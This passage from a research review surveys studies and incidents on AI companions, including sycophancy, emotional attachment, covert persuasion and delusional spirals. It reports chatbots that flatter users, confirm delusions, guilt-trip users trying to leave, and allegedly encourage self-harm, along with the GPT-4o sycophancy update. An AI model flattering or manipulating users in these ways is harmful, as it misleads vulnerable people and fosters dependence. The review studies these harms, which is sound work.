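It is less clear what these results imply for companion chatbots. An assistant seems odd if it interrupts a recipe to discuss welfare policy, but a friend can bring up almost anything, so a companion might have many more chances to persuade. In a side experiment during the third week, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly told some copies to present social media favourably. Opinion shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when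 the conversation is already on the relevant subject.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Attachment forms more slowly than opinions change, so experiments on it usually last weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

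The differences between these groups were tiny. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03) and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

Even these comparisons aren't purely random, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which was affected by whether they used voice or text. Voice users averaged about six minutes a day and text users 4.35. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment.

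The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but can't account for someone who went through a breakup in the second week and then talked to ChatGPT every night.

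The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The trial also included little heavy use. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest was under 28 minutes a day, or barely more than three hours a week. All of the ChatGPT and Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' survey exceeded three hours a week.

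### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality and kept the format the same. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts to create five versions. The warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version for a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and the other half UK policy.

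The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the versions that avoided a relationship:

| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Reliance, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
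| Believing that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

Over time, people liked the relationship-seeking versions less but felt sadder when conversations with them ended. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. The chatbot's warmth added about one person to this group for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal topics.

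None of this establishes full dependence, which requires that people struggle to cut down and that the habit displaces something else. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it. The trial's clearer result is that four weeks of warmth from the AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

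A moderately warm version of the model produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to the moderately warm level.

The finding about consciousness is a rare case of a relationship-seeking chatbot changing what people believe. The change appeared after a month of conversations, but not in a separate group who talked to the chatbot once. Kokotajlo guessed in 2021 that chatbots which describe their feelings would become popular and might affect what people believe about machines. The trial supports the second part, though the change was small and most participants still thought AI isn't conscious.

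### Saying goodbye

At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot even though it took extra time. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a user who exchanges four rounds of messages with a chatbot and then says it has to leave. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and sorted them by hand. In some replies the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, in others it pressed the user with questions, and in others it ignored the goodbye.

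Five of the six apps used tactics of this kind, and the tactics raised engagement in an experiment with members of the general public, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an annotated bibliography. This is the clearest laboratory evidence of manipulation by companion chatbots, because guilt about leaving isn't evidence about whether the user should stay. The harm in any one case may be only a few lost minutes. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people react to a single farewell, so their experiment can't show whether months of such replies make a chatbot harder to give up. They also used a simulated user, and an app may respond differently to a real person it has talked to for a year.

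### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in participants' browsers. The two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and had more contact with people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Mood and general well-being didn't change detectably.

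Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. The researchers think chatbots may reduce the everyday contact that ordinarily relieves loneliness, such as asking a colleague or a friend for help. In written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned asking people questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

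If this is right, some of the loneliness that critics blame on AI companions comes from chatbots in general. An hour with a companion may then not affect loneliness much more than an hour of other chatbot use.

The effect is small, though, and participants knew what they were giving up, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. That is far below the $450 average that forecasters predicted chatbot users would demand, and this requirement would have excluded the people most attached to their chatbots.

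*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a smaller trial of companionship itself, in which researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The groups did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

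### Flattering advice

Sycophancy could connect attachment with belief, because people may return to a chatbot that tells them they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

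The researchers then had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight turns with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Compared with the non-flattering chatbot, the flattering one left people 1.03 points more convinced on a seven-point scale that they were in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

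In those imagined quarrels, the non-flattering reply agreed with the forum that the person was wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, suggests that the groups also differed because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

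*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to take problems to the chatbot relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

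More reassuringly, three weeks of flattery did not reduce people's intellectual humility or make them more certain than the neutral group. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not lead them to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked whether people felt in the right and would make amends, but it suggests that the harm found depends on what flattery is compared with and what people are asked.

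When people in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments could choose among all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that trains on users' immediate preferences would therefore have a reason to make its chatbot more flattering, even if it did not intend to increase attachment.

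### Why the two literatures rarely meet

The main trials differ in how long people talked to a chatbot and in what the researchers measured:

| Trial | People | Contact | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | About 9 minutes a conversation | Agreement with a political position |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | 12 weeks | Support for universal basic income |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | One 8-turn conversation | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends |
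| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Where people seek advice, satisfaction with social life |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Loneliness, socialising, dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Attachment, health, beliefs about AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks without AI | Loneliness, contact with other people |

The time required probably explains part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded more than 91,000 conversations averaging nine minutes, or about 14,000 hours. Kirk and colleagues' main trial had one thirty-eighth as many people but took about 5,000 hours, over a third as much time, because each person took part for seven and a half minutes a day for 20 days. Persuasion researchers need large samples to compare many models and arguments, so it is impractical for them to have every participant first spend a month forming a friendship with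 the chatbot.

Researchers who study persuasion worry mostly about elections, while those who study attachment worry about loneliness and mental health. Kirk and colleagues came close to studying persuasion and attachment together, because half of their participants spent a month discussing policy with chatbots of varying warmth. But they report results on attachment, health and beliefs about AI, not on whether participants' views on policy changed.

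### Does a bond make people easier to persuade?

No experiment described here gets some people but not others to bond with a chatbot and then has the chatbot try to change the minds of both groups, though several test something related.

Velez and colleagues tested whether hidden persuasion worked better on people who had come to trust the assistant in the first four weeks. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among those who trusted it and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). That p-value implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13. Trusted chatbots may have a modest advantage, but even the top of that range is well below the effect of one open conversation. The comparison also concerns trust in an assistant, which is very different from love for a companion.

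Warmth alone doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city's flood defences, showed them a budget that experts recommended, and gave them a chatbot that argued against the experts. The plain version was the most persuasive. Greetings, praise and emojis made the chatbot less persuasive, as did explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies, though combining the two restored some of the loss. People who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to change their minds, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by raising trust. Each person had only one conversation with the chatbot, and emojis may be more irritating from a stranger than from a friend.

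Cheng and colleagues also varied tone in one of their experiments, and flattery had about the same effect whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. It had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Replika's users reported much more affectionate trust than ChatGPT's users did, but these results cast some doubt on the idea that such trust is the source of a companion's influence. A chatbot that seems impartial may have more influence, at least over someone who wants to know who was right.

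In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants had an icebreaker session with a second AI agent, which then joined the discussion as a fellow listener. People were more likely to change their minds when that agent changed its position. Rapport seems to have mattered in this study, but the agent set an example rather than making the argument.

The best evidence for the idea comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot increased reliance by 2.7 points. That measure combines participants' own reports of wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information. A warm chatbot may therefore have more influence over how people handle problems they ask its advice about than over their politics. Nobody has shown that it could use this influence for a purpose of its own.

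A direct test is feasible. Researchers could repeat Kirk and colleagues' month of warm or cold conversations, measure everyone's opinion of some policy, and have each chatbot make the same case for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the groups, they would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 1,568 people per group, or 3,136 in all, slightly fewer than Velez and colleagues recruited.

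A month may be too short to produce the kind of bond that worries people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for five days, and found that repeated contact increased closeness more than giving the chatbot personal information about the user did. People who have talked to the same AI companion for years may be closer to it than participants in any trial could become. Zhang and colleagues surveyed established Character.AI users but did not experiment on them. A researcher could recruit people who already have a companion and randomly assign them to hear an argument from it or from an unfamiliar chatbot. That would require cooperation from a company that makes companions, and users who consent to having their own companion try to persuade them.

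## Reports from deployed chatbots

Trials last a few weeks and enrol volunteers, so they are unlikely to include the rare people whom a chatbot harms badly. Company reports, chat logs, hospital records and lawsuits do include some of them. But these sources seldom have a control group, so they are much better evidence of what happened than of why it happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

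On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

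The problem came partly from how OpenAI used feedback. At this stage of training, a model writes replies to a prompt, and the company scores them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

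An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A man tells ChatGPT that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell a product he has never tested. A candid reply gets a main score of 0.7 and a thumbs score of 0.6, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score makes up 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.67 to 0.62. If it makes up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

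OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It released the model because of the good test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how much people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It had seen less of this a year earlier, and the use "wasn't a primary focus". The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the company had not studied its users' emotional attachment until it joined MIT researchers for the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues described. By then ChatGPT was almost two years old, and Replika had been available for about seven.

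This is unusually direct evidence about what a developer foresaw. OpenAI wrote it a week after an embarrassing failure and had a reason to present the use as new, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how little attention it had paid. The company knew about the use but gave it too little weight. Its staff had discussed sycophancy for a while and were already researching emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the checks before a release.

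### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes GPT-5 as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and it finally retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

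The protests show that some people were attached to a particular model, not just to having a chatbot, since all of them could use GPT-5. The number who felt this way is unknown, because some protesters simply preferred the old model's writing and people content with GPT-5 had little reason to post. Grief at losing a model also doesn't prove dependence. But the episode suggests that a company can lose goodwill by making its chatbot less flattering, because some paying customers will experience the improvement as a loss.

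### OpenAI's estimates of distress

Six months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress when they talk to ChatGPT. The table gives the figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the number of people they imply, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week at about that time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
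|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that catching most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of users for emotional attachment, those errors would account for two-thirds of the reported figure.

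The estimates don't show what ChatGPT contributed. Some people in any population of 800 million will be suicidal in a given week, and many of them would be suicidal without a chatbot. Attachment is different, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI looked for users who seemed exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to dependence. Its estimate of 0.15% is one-fortieth of the 6% of US adults who told AP-NORC that they used AI for companionship every day. The populations differ, but the gap suggests that OpenAI's software would not flag most companion use as dependence.

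OpenAI also reported that its latest update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. The company itself defined what counted as a desirable reply, and the clinicians who checked such replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, which may be a more lasting change.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

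*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looks for a wider kind of influence. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really see it that way. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time.

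Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. Claude rated 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

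| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements over to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user lets Claude make personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because people who come to regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

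The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for each of health and society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about his marriage.

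Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. Most often, a user brought a suspicion, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built on the answer. In one group of conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that people were being stalked. In another, it called people's partners narcissistic or abusive after hearing one side, and users ended relationships on that basis. These users asked for Claude's verdicts, whereas manipulation is usually pictured as someone with a goal working on a reluctant target.

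Claude also rated each conversation for attachment, which ranged from none to treating the chatbot as a partner or losing one's sense of self without it. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with stronger attachment were more likely to contain signs of actual harm. Of the study's four risk factors, attachment and deference to Claude as an authority had the strongest associations. This is relevant to whether a bond makes people easier to influence, which no experiment has tested directly. But the association may be partly an artefact, because the same model rated attachment and harm from the same transcript, and people who confide more in Claude also reveal more evidence of harm.

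Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. One possibility is that Claude improved at ordinary tasks. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations were disempowering and 40 were complaints about faulty code, removing those complaints by fixing the code would raise the disempowering share from 5% to 8.3% (5 out of 60), even though the number of disempowering conversations hadn't changed.

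Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or judgement, since many of them said they regretted it. OpenAI had added this kind of signal to GPT-4o's training, and these results suggest why that went wrong. Companies can limit the damage, though. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict people's preferences, it neither clearly favoured nor clearly penalised disempowering replies.

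### Delusional spirals

Some reports describe people who came to believe something bizarre over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the complete logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. About half of the 19 developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light. One planned a church, and one died by suicide.

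The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, compared with around 300 per person in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Experiments have therefore not tested use anywhere near this heavy.

A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' 77.9% of the time. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, and 21.2% as implying that the chatbot was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to become romantic.

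Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion, so their study can't measure how often heavy use ends in delusion. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but it was ChatGPT's default for much of the period, so its large share isn't evidence that it is more dangerous than other models. Similar behaviour appeared in the GPT-5 logs.

Hospital records show roughly how often such cases reach a doctor. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. Moore and colleagues report that a similar search of psychiatric notes in Denmark found 38 patients whose chatbot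 use may have harmed them.

The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot use and recorded it. Bergson and colleagues think it agrees with OpenAI's estimates of possible psychosis or mania. But it can't confirm those estimates, because it is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users or messages in one week. Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Far more people were using chatbots by then, so most cases would probably have come after that release even if every model were equally risky.

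### Spiralism

In the spring of 2025, many Reddit users began announcing that their chatbots had woken up. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) traces the pattern through hundreds of accounts. Users introduced a named AI persona, often as a friend or romantic partner, and posted manifestos it had written about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Some then shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez calls this loose set of beliefs "spiralism".

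Lopez found almost no such posts before January 2025, a few in the following months, and a surge at the start of April. The surge began about three weeks before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which commentators had blamed for it. Lopez suspects an earlier update, from March 27. The surge also began before April 10, when ChatGPT became able to remember past chats, a feature that users credited with helping their personas persist.

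Lopez thinks most of these relationships harmed the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that psychosis was "the exception, not the rule". Heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible. Romantic or sexual role-play with AI did not, which surprised her. If she is right, a forecaster who watched only companion apps would have missed spiralism, because it started among users of a general assistant who mostly weren't looking for a companion.

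This was an informal survey by one person, and people who kept such a relationship private don't appear in it. Lopez also writes as if the personas had interests of their own and recruited humans to serve them. A simpler explanation is that people copied prompts that worked, and that similar models responded to similar prompts with similar mysticism. Kokotajlo had imagined a similar feedback loop in his 2021 scenario.

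Spiralism may be the closest thing to value drift documented outside a laboratory. On many Reddit accounts, posts about the AI replaced almost all posts about the person's earlier interests. Some people began campaigning for AI rights, although Lopez thinks this usually fitted values they already held. A Reddit history can't show whether the change lasted or whether these people would still endorse it a year later.

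### Cause and earlier illness

Nobody knows how often chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. "AI psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that existing evidence can't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Although this was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the patients, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

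Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026) report the case of a man in his thirties who became manic and psychotic after using drugs. A chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin regard the chatbot as one factor but not the main cause. But a chatbot can still do serious harm by leading someone to reject treatment, even if it did not cause the illness.

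Coincidence will also produce many cases. At an illustrative rate of one new case of psychosis per 4,000 people a year, 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would become psychotic each year even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. Many of them would have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions, and their logs would be disturbing. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, starting before anyone becomes ill, and have access to both their messages and their medical records.

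### The Character.AI lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide earlier that year after sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Other families also sued. In one case, a chatbot allegedly suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

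In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. Google had rehired the founders and licensed Character.AI's technology. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths and injuries. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the agreement.

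Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced age checks. Lawyers for the families told Nolan they worried about how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect young users who had become emotionally dependent on them.

Kentucky's attorney general also sued the company, and in October 2026 Horwitz (2026) reported new details from the state's complaint in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. No court has ruled on the allegations. Four days after the report, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said that it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. The company was earning only about $1.50 a year from each user, which made lawsuits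 especially dangerous for it.

Forty attorneys general have since asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and users' private conversations in any sale. They point out that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

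General assistants face similar claims. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of causing dependency, delusions and suicides. The parents of Adam Raine had sued earlier over the death of their 16-year-old son, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible. Florida has also sued the company. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the argument that chatbots are protected by Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Some of these cases may therefore reach trial, where both sides would have to present evidence about what caused the harm.

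### Laws on companion chatbots

By late 2026 at least two US states had laws in force that specifically cover companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, and legislators passed both after Garcia had sued. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. California's requires that disclosure when a reasonable person might be misled. It also adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break, but neither law bans minors from companion chatbots. In the European Union, the European Commission proposed a ban on certain manipulative AI systems in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The ban took effect in February 2025 and applies to AI of every kind, but it covers only techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

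## Forecasting manipulation, dependence and value drift

Whether a forecast of AI's risks should include companion use depends on the risk. Including it may add little to an estimate of how far chatbots shift public opinion, but companion use could account for most of an estimate of dependence. For value drift, there is no agreed way to make an estimate. Most of the inputs below are illustrative because the real ones are unknown, so the calculations mainly show which missing numbers matter.

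### Manipulation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. A forecast also needs a third number, because some of the effect wears off:

population shift = share exposed × average shift × fraction that persists

Suppose 5% of adults use companion chatbots, which shift their users' opinion of some policy by an average of 3 points out of 100, and 40% of that shift persists. The average opinion among all adults then moves by 0.05 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.06 points. Suppose also that 50% of adults use a general assistant, which shifts their opinion by only 0.5 points with the same persistence. That moves the average by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 points. Companions therefore move the average less, even though they have six times as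 much effect on each user. If the two shifts add up, a forecaster who left out companions would predict 0.1 points instead of 0.16.

"Exposed" has to mean people who encounter an attempt to persuade them, a smaller group than people who use the product. Velez and colleagues found this difference with their secretly persuasive assistant.

How long the effects last also varies widely. In one experiment in *A Framework*, a single conversation with a chatbot moved opinion on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points (57%) remained after five weeks. People talk to a companion every day, however. If each day's talk added 0.1 points and 5% of the accumulated shift faded daily, the total would level off at 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 points. Influence may not build up this steadily, and it hardly built up at all in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

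### Direction and distribution

Shifts in people's values move the average much only if they tend to go the same way. If chatbots move 1,000 people by 3 points each in the same direction, the average moves by 3 points. If each person's direction is random, the average typically moves by only about 3 ÷ √1,000, or 0.1 points, although each person has changed just as much. With a million people, it would typically move by about 0.003 points.

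Chatbots from different companies can push people in the same direction without anyone planning it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults give advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed text that AI had written. Although the researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value, all three shifted people's priorities towards personal goals such as achievement, and away from their obligations to others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the fixed text. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

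Sycophancy is harder to classify. A chatbot that agrees with both sides of a quarrel pushes their opinions in opposite directions, so their average view of who was at fault may not change. But both sides may become more certain that they are right, which would raise their average certainty. A forecaster therefore has to choose which outcome to forecast before deciding whether the effects cancel.

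Averages also hide the people whom a chatbot affects most. The 0.06 points in the example could come from 5% of adults each keeping a shift of 1.2 points, which hardly matters to any of them. It could also come from one adult in a thousand moving by 60 points, which would transform the opinions of 260,000 people in a country of 260 million adults. A forecast of harm should give the share of people who move by more than some large amount, such as 20 points, as well as the average.

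Even then, the formula gives the amount of persuasion, and only some persuasion is manipulation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how companion use might lead to manipulation. Agreeable replies would bring a user back, the user would reveal more worries each time, and the chatbot would then exploit them to steer the user towards a hidden goal. The paper presents this as a mechanism to test, since existing studies have not established the whole sequence.

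### Dependence

Dependence lasts, so a forecaster has to track the people who are already dependent as well as the new cases. The number works like the water in a bath. It rises as people become dependent and falls as they recover, and it stops changing when the two flows are equal:

number dependent = users × monthly rate of onset ÷ monthly rate of recovery

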